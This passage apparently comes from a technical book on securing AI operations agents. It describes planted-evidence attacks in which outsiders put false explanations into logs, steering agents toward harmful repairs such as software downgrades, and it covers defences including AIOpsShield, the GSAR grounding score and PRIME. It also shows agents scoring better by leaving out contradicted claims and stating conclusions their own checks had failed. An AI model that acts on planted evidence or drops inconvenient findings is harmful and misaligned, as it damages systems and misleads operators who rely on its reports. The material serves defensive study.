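An agent that follows its data closely will also follow false data. In Aggarwal's market experiment, the false figures came from the experimenter. Planted evidence is false content that an attacker causes a real monitoring system to record, so it reaches the agent in the same way as every other record. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested whether outsiders can use it to steer agents that diagnose and repair computer systems. They also built a defence, AIOpsShield. (AIOps is short for AI for IT operations.)

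### How outside text gets into the logs

Strangers can send requests to a public service, and when a request fails, engineers need some of what the sender submitted to find out why. Systems therefore usually record it, as checkout's log does with the name from a rejected payment form. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on investigating cloud intrusions, notes that providers are right to record such text faithfully, but that doing so passes text from strangers to every program that reads the log.

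The outsider doesn't need a password and doesn't alter any stored record. The checkout service wrote the entry, so a digital signature on the log would be valid. Only the text in one field came from outside. An agent judging the entry has to know both which component wrote it and who could supply the text in that field.

### Why a false explanation works better than a command

An attacker can plant a command in a log entry, or a false explanation of an error along with a harmful repair. Developers train models to distrust commands found in data, but the agent is looking for an explanation, so it can accept a false one without departing from its task. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes the same gap in other kinds of agent, where defences now catch planted commands well but miss planted facts.

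Pasquini and colleagues used three demonstration applications whose only faults were the errors the researchers provoked. They combined the applications with two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended or carried out the harmful repair.

| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
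| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade to a version with a known flaw 93%, software from an untrusted source 88%, weaker security setting 88% |

The average success rate was 90%, although the paper's breakdown of failures lists 20 failed runs out of 180, which would make it 88.9%. Another model judged the outcomes, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand. The attack succeeded least often on the hotel application because outside text reached that application's monitoring data only in garbled form.

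As a control, the researchers replaced the false explanations with ten explicit commands and tried each three times in the set-up that was easiest to attack. None succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs and ignored it in 42.9%. Since the text arrived in the same way as before, the false explanation must account for the difference. However, *LogJack* (2026) found one model that usually followed commands it read in logs.

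The main experiment tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which date from 2024 and 2025, so the 90% figure is not an estimate for current models. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 than against GPT-4o, and may succeed less often still against newer models. But they still succeeded 82.2% of the time against Flash with GPT-4.1. When the same combination inspected the systems without being prompted by an alert, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

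Requiring an engineer to approve the repair may not help much. The agents often combined the false explanation with true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software, and these details make the diagnosis look well researched.

### Tests on real companies

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a criminal misleading an operations agent with false log entries. The closest evidence comes from Tenet, a security company that planted false error reports for AI coding assistants to read. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026), assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that a later Tenet demonstration using security logs worked nine times out of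 ten.

Researchers ran these tests, and the figures come from a company that has released a tool to defend against such attacks. The results still show that the problem extends beyond demonstration applications. The lack of confirmed criminal attacks is only slightly reassuring, because a successful attack would look like an authorised agent making a poor repair.

### Why a check against the logs passes

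Suppose an outsider plants a false explanation in the shop's checkout log. It blames the timeouts on a fault in the orders database's software and recommends a harmful change. The agent accepts it, and its report cites a record for each claim:

| Claim in the report | Cited record | Does the record contain it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment calls are timing out | Checkout log | Yes | Yes |
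| The database reached full load | Database metric | Yes | Yes |
| A software fault in the database causes the timeouts | Planted log entry | Yes | No |

A program that checks each claim against its citation will approve all three. The third claim will pass because the agent took it from the same record the program checks it against. A stricter comparison or a second agent reading the same log would give the same result.

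The checker could instead treat the entry as evidence that someone sent this text to the shop, but not that the text is true. The third claim would then have no support. To do this, the checker has to identify which field came from outside.

A record that the outsider couldn't influence would also help. The early trace shows an order lookup of 12 milliseconds, which doesn't fit a database fault that causes five-second timeouts, so the agent has a contradiction to investigate. This only works if such a record exists, and the defence in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explicitly assumes that an attacker leaves at least one trustworthy source of monitoring data.

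### How AIOpsShield replaces outside text

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) lists among its safeguards the common recommendation to keep monitoring data separate from instructions. This helps against planted commands, but it doesn't stop a false explanation, because the agent would still read it as data. AIOpsShield therefore removes all outside text without trying to judge whether it is malicious.

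It first has to find out which fields can hold such text. The operator runs steps 1 to 4 before the agent goes into service, when no real user's text is involved:

1. A program lists the places where the application accepts input from outside. The operator can add any that it missed.
2. AIOpsShield sends a harmless marker, a string that occurs nowhere else, through each of these places.
3. It collects all the logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker, including slightly altered forms. If a field contains the marker, outsiders can write to that field.
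4. It creates a template for each kind of record in which it found the marker. The template divides the record into named fields and labels those that held the marker as untrusted.
5. Once the agent is working, AIOpsShield compares everything the agent retrieves with the templates. It replaces each untrusted value with the name of the field and a number.

In the shop, the process might look like this:

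| Stage | Record |
|---|---|
| Setup, with marker | `09:00:00 WARN checkout rejected name "MARKER-71"` |
| Template | time, level, service, fixed text, customer name (untrusted) |
| Later, in the stored log | `14:03:20 WARN checkout rejected name "Zoë Martin"` |
| What the agent reads | `14:03:20 WARN checkout rejected name "Customer#12"` |

The same value always gets the same label, even in later investigations, so an agent can tell whether 40 errors involve one customer or 40. The stored log keeps the original text for engineers.

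Ordinary code can divide a record into fields if the record has a strict format. For looser log messages, a language model writes a regular expression, a pattern that matches text. A pattern that fits the marker might fail on text with unusual characters, so AIOpsShield substitutes five random strings for the marker and requires a single pattern that matches all the resulting records. If the pattern fails, the model receives an error message and tries again. Pasquini and colleagues still advise having a person check the patterns, since no automatic test can cover every possible input.

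### Protection and cost

The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel application and 132 for the online shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded, because AIOpsShield replaced every planted text before the agent could read it.

This test favoured the defence because AIOpsShield uses the same software as the attack to look for inputs, so it had already examined the routes the attack would take. An attacker who found another route might get through, because a record that matches no template reaches the agent unchanged.

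Pasquini and colleagues reply that defenders have the advantage because they know their own source code, while attackers usually see only part of the system. This is reasonable for a fixed version of an application, but a new release can add log messages that no template covers, so the operator would have to repeat the setup whenever the software changes.

To test whether AIOpsShield hurts normal performance, the researchers ran Flash with GPT-4.1 on 12 ordinary diagnosis and repair tasks, three times each, without any attack. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and in 17 of 36 with it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, repeats the conclusion that the defence works without hurting normal performance.

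The evidence that AIOpsShield does not lower the agent's success rate is weak. The agent failed five of the 12 tasks every time, with or without AIOpsShield, so those tasks could not reveal any loss. There are also too few runs to rule out a drop of ten percentage points. The benchmark's tasks use only the social network and the hotel application, so the test left out the online shop, which has the most templates.

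### When the agent needs the outside text

AIOpsShield is based on the assumption that text from users is rarely needed to diagnose a fault. The 12 tasks used to check whether it impairs normal diagnosis barely test this assumption, because each involves either a wrong network port or a missing database user. Both are mistakes in a system's internal settings, and an agent can find them without reading anything a customer typed.

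Other faults depend on what the customer typed. Suppose the shop's payment form rejects every name with an accented letter. An engineer who saw Zoë, José and Søren in the log would soon suspect the accents, but an agent that sees Customer#12, Customer#13 and Customer#14 can only tell that several customers had the same problem.

The labels do preserve some clues. One clue in Grafana's index incident was a surge of distinct values in a single field. If AIOpsShield had replaced those values, each would still have had its own label, so an agent could have counted them, but the labels would have hidden that the values were large blocks of structured text.

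For the faults in between, ordinary code could add to each label a short description of the text, such as its length and whether it contains accented letters. The attacker could still influence the description but could no longer use it to suggest a repair. Nobody has tested this, and the operator would have to guess in advance which properties will matter.

The assumption is weakest in security work. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of language models that read security logs, points out that the text an attacker sends is part of the evidence the model has to analyse. An agent investigating a break-in may need to read a suspicious web address or the user names that someone tried. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on security agents too, but AIOpsShield would remove much of the text those agents need. A security team might let an isolated model that cannot take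 actions read the original text, but that model could still pass on a false explanation.

### False data that AIOpsShield cannot remove

A field counts as trusted if the marker never appeared in it. This shows only that the setup found no way for an outsider to write to it, so several kinds of false data remain:

- **A compromised internal source.** If an attacker controls the payment service, that service can report false durations in fields that normally hold reliable numbers.
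- **Other material the agent reads.** An attacker may be able to alter a repair guide or install a malicious tool, and neither passes through the public inputs that the setup examined.
- **Text without a regular structure.** If a message has no stable pattern, a template may remove only part of the outside text.
- **Misleading numbers.** An outsider can raise a real error count by sending many bad requests. AIOpsShield replaces the text in those requests but leaves the count as it is.

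Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge the first three limits in general terms and recommend several layers of defence, including restrictions on what the agent can do. An agent without permission to install software from unapproved sources cannot carry out that repair, even if the false explanation misleads it.

### Signs of tampering

Other checks look for signs that someone has interfered with the data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose three such signs in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, for agents that use performance data to adjust their own behaviour. In their example, a coding agent chooses software libraries by how often each has worked, and an attacker falsely reports failures for a safe library and successes for a malicious one. The same signs can be useful when an agent diagnoses faults.

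An operator can look for tampering by comparing the number of events a component sent with the number the monitoring system received. If checkout sent 10,000 log entries and the store holds 9,400, someone may have deleted 600. A network fault or deliberate sampling could also explain the gap, so the operator needs to know how large it normally is.

**One source dominating a statistic.** Suppose 200 of the shop's last 1,000 payment attempts failed, which is a failure rate of 20%. One account made 190 of the attempts and caused 180 of the failures. Without that account, the rate is

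$$\frac{200-180}{1000-190} = \frac{20}{810} \approx 2.5\%.$$

The 20% therefore mostly reflects one account and is poor evidence of a general payment problem. It doesn't prove an attack, though. A single honest customer triggered Grafana's index incident, and an agent that discarded that customer's data as suspicious would have missed the cause.

**Changed success criteria.** Someone can make a system look healthy, or faulty, by changing the rule that defines success. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a rule that used to count web status code 200 (the request worked) and now counts 404 (page not found). In the shop, an attacker could raise the alert limit for checkout from one second to ten. Every measurement would still be accurate, but checkouts that took between one and ten seconds would no longer trigger the alert. Operators also change such limits for good reasons, so the warning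 sign is an unauthorised change.

Zhang and colleagues argue for these checks but report no measurements of how often they catch tampering or raise false alarms. Applying them to the shop shows that they cover different cases:

| What the attacker does | Event counts | One source dominates | Success criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a false explanation into a real log entry | Match | Only if most of the requests come from one source | Unchanged |
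| Deletes entries from the log store | Differ | Not necessarily | Unchanged |
| Sends many failing payments from one account | Match | Yes | Unchanged |
| Raises the alert limit | Match | No | Changed |
| Swaps two durations in every early trace | Match | No | Unchanged |

The event counts in the first row match because checkout wrote one entry and the store received one. A planted explanation can therefore pass all three checks, so AIOpsShield's replacement of outside text is useful despite its limits.

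Neither AIOpsShield nor these three signs would reveal the swapped durations in the last row. To detect them, the shop would need a record that an intruder in its trace store could not have changed, such as the card provider's log of the same calls.

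## Scoring a report's claims against its evidence with GSAR

Many of the wrong diagnoses in the earlier cases came from agents that had read authentic data, so protecting the logs would not have prevented them. The finished report can also be checked against the evidence before anyone acts on it. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes an automatic check of this kind from Oracle, called Grounding-Stratified Adaptive Replanning, for teams of agents that investigate incidents. One agent reads the database records, another reads the network records and so on, and a separate agent combines their findings into a report. GSAR scores the report and then sends it out, has it rewritten or reopens the investigation.

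### How GSAR calculates the score

A language model acting as a judge reads the report and the raw results of the agents' queries. It splits the report into single claims and assigns each to one of four groups:

- **Grounded ($G$):** the evidence supports the claim.
- **Ungrounded ($U$):** the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it.
- **Contradicted ($X$):** the evidence conflicts with it.
- **Complementary ($K$):** it adds a valid perspective that doesn't conflict with the grounded claims, such as a second possible cause.

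The judge also notes what kind of evidence each claim relies on. Each kind has a weight, which an operator can change:

| Kind of evidence | Default weight |
|---|---|
| Direct match with a query result | 1.00 |
| Specific figure from an agent's findings | 0.95 |
| The alert that started the investigation | 0.90 |
| Complementary finding | 0.85 |
| Combination of several agents' findings | 0.80 |
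| Absence of a signal | 0.70 |
| The model's own inference | 0.60 |
| General technical knowledge | 0.60 |

Ordinary code then adds up the weights in each group, written $W(G)$ and so on, and calculates

$$S = \frac{W(G) + W(K)}{W(G) + W(U) + r\,W(X) + W(K)}.$$

The penalty $r$, 0.5 by default, determines how much contradicted claims count. Kamelhar presents the formula as a simplification of Dempster-Shafer theory that omits Dempster's rule because query results from one investigation are not independent.

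The score determines what happens next:

| Score | Action | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | Proceed: send the report out unchanged | None |
| 0.65 to 0.80 | Regenerate: rewrite the report using the same evidence | One model call and no new queries |
| Below 0.65 | Replan: revise the plan and send agents to investigate again | Typically 10 to 100 times the cost of a rewrite |

The judge scores each new version of the report. It can also abstain, which leads to a new investigation. GSAR stops after two new investigations and marks the report as degraded if it still falls short.

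Rewriting a report is the right remedy when the evidence is sound but the wording overstates it. According to Kamelhar, this is the most common failure in Oracle's production logs, though the paper gives no figures. Missing evidence also leads to ungrounded claims, so the two failures can't be told apart by the score. Rewriting can soften or remove an unsupported cause, but it can't add the record needed to support it.

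### Leaving out a contradicted claim

Suppose an agent blames the shop's database for the slow checkout, and the judge labels its claims as follows:

| Claim | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Payment calls timed out after five seconds | Grounded | 1.0 |
| The database reached full load | Grounded | 1.0 |
| The overloaded database caused the timeouts | Ungrounded | 0.6 |
| Order lookups took almost five seconds | Contradicted by the trace | 1.0 |

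The score is

$$S = \frac{2.0}{2.0 + 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1.0} \approx 0.645,$$

so GSAR orders a new investigation. This is a good outcome, because the trace shows a lookup of 12 milliseconds and points to the card provider.

If the agent leaves out the fourth claim, the score rises to $2.0/2.6 \approx 0.769$ and GSAR only requires a rewrite, even though the diagnosis hasn't changed and the trace is still evidence against it. Kamelhar's worked example has the same problem. Deleting its one contradicted claim raises the score from 0.757 to 0.82, enough for the report to go out.

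The formula only counts claims that are in the report, so it cannot detect the omission. A claim that the agent has dropped is no longer in $X$, and Kamelhar's proof shows that dropping contradicted claims raises the score whenever $r$ is above zero. Oracle's *GSAR* documentation nevertheless lists the penalty as protection against silently dropped contradictions, on the grounds that it keeps them in the denominator. Setting $r$ to zero would remove the advantage of dropping them, but stating a contradicted claim would then carry no penalty.

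With the default penalty, a false claim also counts half as much against the report as an unsupported claim of the same weight. If the agents had never retrieved the trace, the judge would have labelled the fourth claim ungrounded and the score would have been 0.556. Finding evidence that the claim is false therefore raises the score.

The judge receives the raw evidence, and its output has fields for gaps and contradictions, but these fields don't affect $S$. Software could compare successive drafts and keep a contradicted claim on the list until a new draft corrects it. This would catch contradicted claims that disappear in a rewrite, but not a contradiction that no draft mentioned.

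To catch those, a check has to start from the evidence. *Beyond Precision* (2026) scores an answer partly on recall, the share of relevant facts it covers. This requires a list of those facts, like the witnesses in APTInvestBench, which nobody has during a real incident. A practical substitute might be to go through the records the agent retrieved and require the report to explain any that don't fit its diagnosis.

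### An unsupported cause among true observations

A report can also pass with an unsupported diagnosis if it contains enough true statements. Nine grounded observations with a weight of 1 and one ungrounded causal claim with a weight of 0.6 give

$$S = \frac{9}{9 + 0.6} \approx 0.94.$$

The report goes out unchanged even though its recommendation depends on the one unsupported claim. Three observations are enough for this to happen, because $n/(n+0.6)$ reaches 0.80 at $n = 2.4$. If the evidence contradicts the causal claim, the claim's effective weight falls to 0.3 and two observations are enough.

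GSAR's weights add to the problem. They reflect how strong a kind of evidence is, which makes sense for grounded claims. But GSAR applies the same weights to ungrounded claims, so an unsupported inference lowers the score less than an unsupported measurement does, and a diagnosis is usually an inference.

To explain why GSAR is needed, Oracle's documentation describes a report that cites three log lines, two metric readings and an alert, all real, and attributes an outage to a configuration change. The evidence shows only that the change came 30 seconds before the outage. If the report states each of the six facts once and the judge labels the cause ungrounded, the default weights give a score of $5.9/6.5 \approx 0.91$, which is high enough that GSAR would approve the report.

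Oracle's *GSAR Typed Grounding*, a programming example, includes a stricter profile that requires a score of 0.95 to proceed. Under that profile, a report would need 12 observations to outweigh an unsupported cause, and a long incident report could easily contain that many.

Complementary claims can have the same effect. The shop report scored 0.769 without its contradicted claim. If we add the sentence "A slow card provider is also plausible" and the judge labels it complementary, the score rises to 0.826 and the report goes out, even though the new sentence leaves the cause open.

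Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how poorly average scores reflect important errors. They had GPT-4o write answers to 6,733 questions, then remove or falsify the most important fact in each answer. They scored the answers with FActScore, an earlier method that calculates the share of an answer's claims that are supported. For questions with a single answer, falsifying the key fact lowered the average score from 82.6% to 76.6%, and removing it left the score almost unchanged at 82.8%.

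### Weighting claims by what depends on them

The recommendation to relieve the database would still hold if one of the nine observations were wrong, but it would have no basis without the causal claim. The causal claim would need a weight of more than 2.25 to bring that report's score below 0.80, but GSAR's maximum weight is 1. The weight needed also grows with every observation the agent adds.

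A stricter rule avoids averaging. Let $D$ be the set of claims that the recommendation cannot do without, and let $g(c)$ be 1 if claim $c$ is grounded and 0 otherwise. The recommendation passes only if

$$\min_{c \in D} g(c) = 1.$$

Extra observations then make no difference. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses a similar rule for fact-checking, in which one refuted part refutes the whole claim and one uncertain part leaves it uncertain.

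The difficulty is deciding which claims belong in $D$. Wanner and colleagues had a model label claims as vital if they directly answered the question. *MAD-Fact* (2025) gives more weight to claims that appear in more reference answers from other models. But how often a claim appears is a poor guide to whether the recommendation depends on it. Every report on the shop would mention the timeouts, while few might mention how long an order lookup takes, which decides between the two causes. A more direct method would be to remove each claim in turn and ask the judge whether the recommendation still follows.

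A strict rule also rejects more good reports. If the judge recognises each grounded claim 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a recommendation that needs five grounded claims passes 77% of the time. When Wanner and colleagues flagged every answer with an unsupported vital claim, they caught 89.5% of the falsified answers but also flagged 45% of the originals, some of which may have contained real errors. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to one more query, but much more if it delays an urgent repair.

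### Splitting a report into claims

The score also depends on how finely the judge splits the report into claims. "The database reached full load between 14:00 and 14:05" could be one claim about load or two, one about load and one about time. Suppose a report contains two such observations and an unsupported cause. If the judge counts each observation as one grounded claim, the score is 0.769 and the report needs a rewrite. If it splits each observation into two, the score is 0.87 and the same text goes out unchanged.

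Splitting too little is also risky. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes cases where a model left statements with several parts whole and then accepted them on partial evidence. In the shop, "the database reached full load and caused the timeouts" might pass because the metric supports its first half. A manual review in *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for checking answers about veterinary medicine, found splitting problems in 11 of 120 passages, and correcting them barely changed the scores.

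*The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) compared ways of splitting claims. Forcing each claim into separate questions of who, what, when, where, why and how lowered the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, from 88.7% to 61.1% on short Wikipedia claims, because the parts lost their context. Splitting the claims into individual facts instead raised accuracy to 93.3%.

The GSAR paper also describes a failure that splitting a claim can hide. A different source may support each part, even though the sources together don't support the whole claim. The shop's metric and log each support one half of the database diagnosis, but they don't support the causal link between the halves. The judge therefore has to check the causal claim as well as the facts it connects.

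### Tests on Wikipedia claims

Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a public collection of short claims that people checked against Wikipedia and labeled as supported, refuted or not enough information. FEVER contains no metrics, logs or incidents, so the results don't show how well GSAR scores a diagnosis. The judge models may also have seen some of the Wikipedia facts in training, whereas their training data could not have included the load on a particular server.

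In the simplest test, the judge assessed one claim at a time. In a harder test, another model wrote a three-to-five-sentence summary about each claim, instructed to include something the evidence supported, a plausible inference without direct support, and a confident statement that went beyond the evidence. The table shows the results for 200 summaries with each of four judges. The last four rows show what changed when Kamelhar removed one part of the method (an ablation).

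| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 135 | 49 | 24 | 79 |
| Regenerate | 52 | 71 | 84 | 65 |
| Replan | 13 | 80 | 92 | 56 |
| Average score | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Equal weights: change in score | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| No complementary group: change in proceed | −49 | −12 | −12 | −24 |
| No contradiction penalty: change in proceed | +29 | +15 | +18 | +11 |
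| No regenerate option: extra replans | +52 | +71 | +84 | +65 |

Every ablation changed the results in the same direction for all four judges. Kamelhar takes this as confirmation of the design, but much of the agreement follows from the formula. Removing the penalty can never lower a score that is above 0.5, and removing the regenerate option turns every rewrite into a new investigation by definition. The result with equal weights even counts against the default weights, which had raised the scores of deliberately flawed summaries.

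The first row is more informative. If the writing model followed its instructions, every summary contained a confident claim without support, so none should have gone out unchanged. GPT-5.4 let through 135 of the 200, and Opus let through 24. In a run with 1,000 summaries, GPT-5.4 let through 63.1% and Opus 11.7%. An operator who changes the judge would therefore have to set the thresholds again.

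Kamelhar also had Opus grade 50 of the summaries that GPT-5.4 had judged. The grades averaged 1.5 out of 5 and correlated with GSAR's scores at about −0.25. The sample is small, and the true correlation could be zero, but there is no sign that better summaries scored higher. Kamelhar attributes this partly to GPT-5.4 counting remarks such as "the passages do not mention this" as grounded, which raised the scores of summaries that also contained fabrications. For single claims, where there is little to average, the correlation was +0.53 with one grading prompt and +0.25 with another.

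In an earlier ablation on 200 single claims with Opus, GSAR let 100 through with the complementary group and only 18 without it. Kamelhar sees this as the strongest argument for having four groups. But Opus had put 44% of the claims labelled "not enough information" into the complementary group, and a report whose only claim is complementary scores 1. Many of the additional passes were therefore claims that the evidence could not settle. With 1,000 claims, removing the group lowered the pass rate by only 2.1 percentage points, compared with 41 in the earlier test.

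Kamelhar compared GSAR with two existing checks on 200 claims. Vectara's HHEM is a small model trained to estimate whether a text is faithful to its source, and RAGAS has a judge model calculate the share of supported claims:

| Method | Refuted claims caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 100% | 86% |
| RAGAS with GPT-5.4 | 63% | 88% |
| GSAR with GPT-5.4 | 24% | Not reported |
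| GSAR with Opus 4.7 | 6% | Not reported |

The comparison is unfair to GSAR in two ways. HHEM had been trained on FEVER, and any low HHEM score counted as detecting a refuted claim, while GSAR had to label the claim contradicted. But GSAR also gives a score of zero to refuted claims it labels ungrounded, and doesn't send them out. A fairer comparison would count the refuted claims that each method lets through. Kamelhar accepts that GSAR is not competitive in the original comparison and argues that its advantage lies in choosing what to do next. Testing that would require real investigations, to see whether a rewrite or a new query leads to a better diagnosis. Kamelhar suggests AIOpsLab, a benchmark for agents that run cloud services, as the closest available setting.

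Kamelhar recommends using different models to write and judge a report, because a model that judges its own work has the same blind spots. But for Oracle's simpler grounding check, the company's documentation suggests using the same model for both jobs or lowering the threshold if the judge rejects everything. Either step would let more reports through without improving their evidence.

### Measuring similarity instead of support

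A cheaper check does without a judge and measures how closely the report's wording resembles the evidence. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, calculate

$$\text{Support}_{\tau} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{s \in A} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_{c \in C} \cos(f(s), f(c)) \ge \tau\right].$$

Here $A$ is the set of sentences in the answer and $C$ is the set of passages in the evidence. The function $f$ turns a text into a list of numbers based on how often each word occurs, and the cosine measures how similar two lists are. A sentence counts as supported if its highest cosine with any passage is at least $\tau = 0.65$, so the result is the share of sentences that resemble a passage in the evidence.

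Li and colleagues ran three cooperating agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, a question-answering benchmark unrelated to the collection of cloud failures with the same name. Average support was 4.7% for the easiest tasks, 20.1% for the middle level and nearly zero for the hardest. Support correlated at 0.594 with whether a run produced a usable answer. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a run that stops without an answer has no sentences to match. A grader accepted only 12 of 30 usable answers as correct.

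The comparison with a judge model is closer to a test of grounding. The correlation was 0.431, but it came from only ten runs, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8.

Li and colleagues warn that similarity can miss numerical errors and whether one statement follows from another. The shop's trace shows why:

| Text | Order lookup | Card provider |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 12 ms | 4,980 ms |
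| Report | 4,980 ms | 12 ms |

If both texts list the two services and their times in the same words but in a different order, a method that counts words gives them a similarity of 1, although the report blames the wrong service. Conversely, the claim "customers waited more than five seconds to pay" shares almost no words with the evidence that supports it, `checkout latency p95=5.2s`.

Other ways of turning text into numbers account for word order but still measure how similar two texts are. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a claim's similarity to a document by the document's similarity to the question, then uses labeled examples to set a cut-off for the result. A well-chosen cut-off can limit how many errors get through on average, but it can't separate a true claim from a false one with the same score.

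An entailment model is a better inexpensive option, because it is trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Dey and Collomosse used one to check whether the text that a fact-checking model cited supported the claim. On FEVER, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right verdict for 81.7% of claims, but only 47.8% of its "supported" verdicts passed this check. The check is somewhat too strict. In tests with human-selected evidence, 97.8% of the claims it approved were supported, but it missed about a fifth of the supported claims.

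Those tests used single, well-formed sentences, but a diagnosis often has to combine a metric, a log and a trace. An entailment model would also accept a claim taken from a planted log entry. GSAR would then count the entry as a direct match with a query result and give the claim the full weight of 1.

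## Withdrawing a recommendation when its support fails

GSAR scores a report after an agent has written it, so the agent can raise the score by leaving out a claim that the evidence contradicts. To close this loophole, *PRIME* (Precommitted Rules for Inference from Minimal Evidence; Khosravi and Huo, 2026) fixes, before the agent starts, which results may justify each conclusion. A separate program, the runtime, blocks any conclusion that the results don't justify. It also records every result, so a failed check stays on record even if the agent doesn't mention it.

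Khosravi and Huo built PRIME to check records against an organisation's requirements, not to diagnose faults. A typical question is whether a report of a software weakness is complete enough for analysts to investigate.

### One task step by step

One task uses a public security advisory, a notice that describes a weakness in a software package. The agent can reach three conclusions of increasing strength. Each has one or more routes, which are sets of checks that together justify it:

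| Conclusion | Checks that justify it |
|---|---|
| Weak: the advisory has a readable summary | Details present |
| Middle: it is ready for triage | Details present, review flag has the required value, severity present |
| Middle, other route | Details present, first reference has the required type, first reference has a web address |
| Strong: it meets the full protocol | Details present, review flag present and has the required value, severity present, weakness identifier present |

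An investigation might go like this:

1. The runtime points the agent to the strongest conclusion still within reach. The agent reads the details field and finds text there, which justifies the weak conclusion.
2. The agent reads the review flag. The flag exists but has the wrong value, which rules out the strong conclusion and one route to the middle one.
3. The agent tries to report that the advisory is ready for triage. The runtime blocks this and points to the route through the reference.
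4. The agent reads the type of the first reference, which is also wrong. No route to the middle conclusion remains, so the runtime accepts only the weak one.

A curator had reviewed this advisory, and its first reference was a published advisory, but Khosravi and Huo made both checks fail by requiring the invented values "True-alt" and "ADVISORY-alt". The task therefore tests whether an agent follows the stated rules, not whether it can judge an advisory.

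### Results on 480 tasks

The main test has 480 tasks based on public records of software weaknesses, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, and could make up to 20 tool requests per task. It scored 33.3, 66.7 or 100 points for the strongest justified conclusion it reported, and the best possible average was 59.2. In the table, a conclusion counts as unjustified if the source records don't support it, and as premature if the agent reported it before completing the checks for it, even if it was true.

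| Set-up | Unjustified | Premature | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the requirements | 13.0% | 56.9% | 17.9 |
| Agent shown the requirements and its own results | 26.7% | 28.3% | 38.0 |
| PRIME, blocking only | 0% | 0% | 30.1 |
| PRIME, blocking and guidance | 0% | 0% | 45.5 |
| PRIME, with the runtime finishing open checks | 0% | 0% | 59.2 |

Showing the agent the requirements mainly made it answer more often, although it seems to have made the agent less reliable. The agent gave a conclusion on 99% of the answerable tasks instead of 59%, and the share of premature conclusions halved. But instructions alone did not stop it from reporting 67 conclusions when its own results showed a failed check on every route to them.

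Khosravi and Huo acknowledge that the zero for PRIME follows from the design, because the runtime and the scoring use the same rules. It confirms that the software works but can't show that the rules are good. The 26.7% also depends on the design of the tasks, because the researchers put requirements that the record did not meet into 199 of the 480 tasks.

Blocking alone lowered the average score from 38.0 to 30.1, because the agent tended to stop at the first conclusion the runtime would accept. Adding guidance and the extra checks more than made up for this loss. However, a simple script without a language model also reached 59.2, so the agent scored no better than the script when the location of the evidence was known.

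An agent helped only when it had to search under a tight limit. When each check had three possible locations and the agent had just enough requests for the shortest route, it scored 51.5, compared with 40.3 for a script that tried the locations in order. With twice as many requests, the script scored 58.5 and the agent only 48.8, because it stopped early.

### Conditions of the guarantee

PRIME's guarantee holds for any model and any behaviour of the agent, provided that the runtime records results faithfully and the final text contains only conclusions it has accepted. Khosravi and Huo show that

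$$\Pr(\text{unjustified conclusion}) \le \Pr(\text{wrong rule}) + \Pr(\text{wrong result}).$$

In further tests on 240 tasks, the model had to judge passages of text instead of reading fixed fields. PRIME reported unjustified conclusions on 4.6% of these tasks because the runtime accepted some wrong judgments as results. Requiring a second, matching judgment reduced this rate to 0.8% but slightly lowered the score.

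To test the rules, the researchers had a model write them from a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results. They then compared PRIME's conclusions on 600 trials with those of an independent tracker. When the runtime finished open checks, 3.2% of PRIME's conclusions were stronger than the tracker's. Most of the errors occurred because the model had left out a certificate that extends the deadline. Without the extra checks, the figure was 0.3%, because the agent often stopped before it reached the faulty part of the rules. A wrong rule can therefore cause more errors when checking is more thorough.

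PRIME is also guaranteed to reach the strongest justified conclusion if the rules are correct, every check is exact, the evidence is available at a known location and enough requests remain. There must be enough requests to cover checks on conclusions that fail. In one of the paper's examples, two checks would justify the right conclusion, but PRIME first uses three on a stronger conclusion that fails. It therefore needs five requests, and with only four it reports a weaker conclusion than the evidence allows.

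### When nobody knows the routes in advance

An operator can write routes for failures that have happened before. In the online shop, a route might require several traces from the first minutes, all with fast order lookups and slow card payments, before the agent can conclude that the card provider slowed down first. The agent could not lower this requirement after finding a trace that didn't fit.

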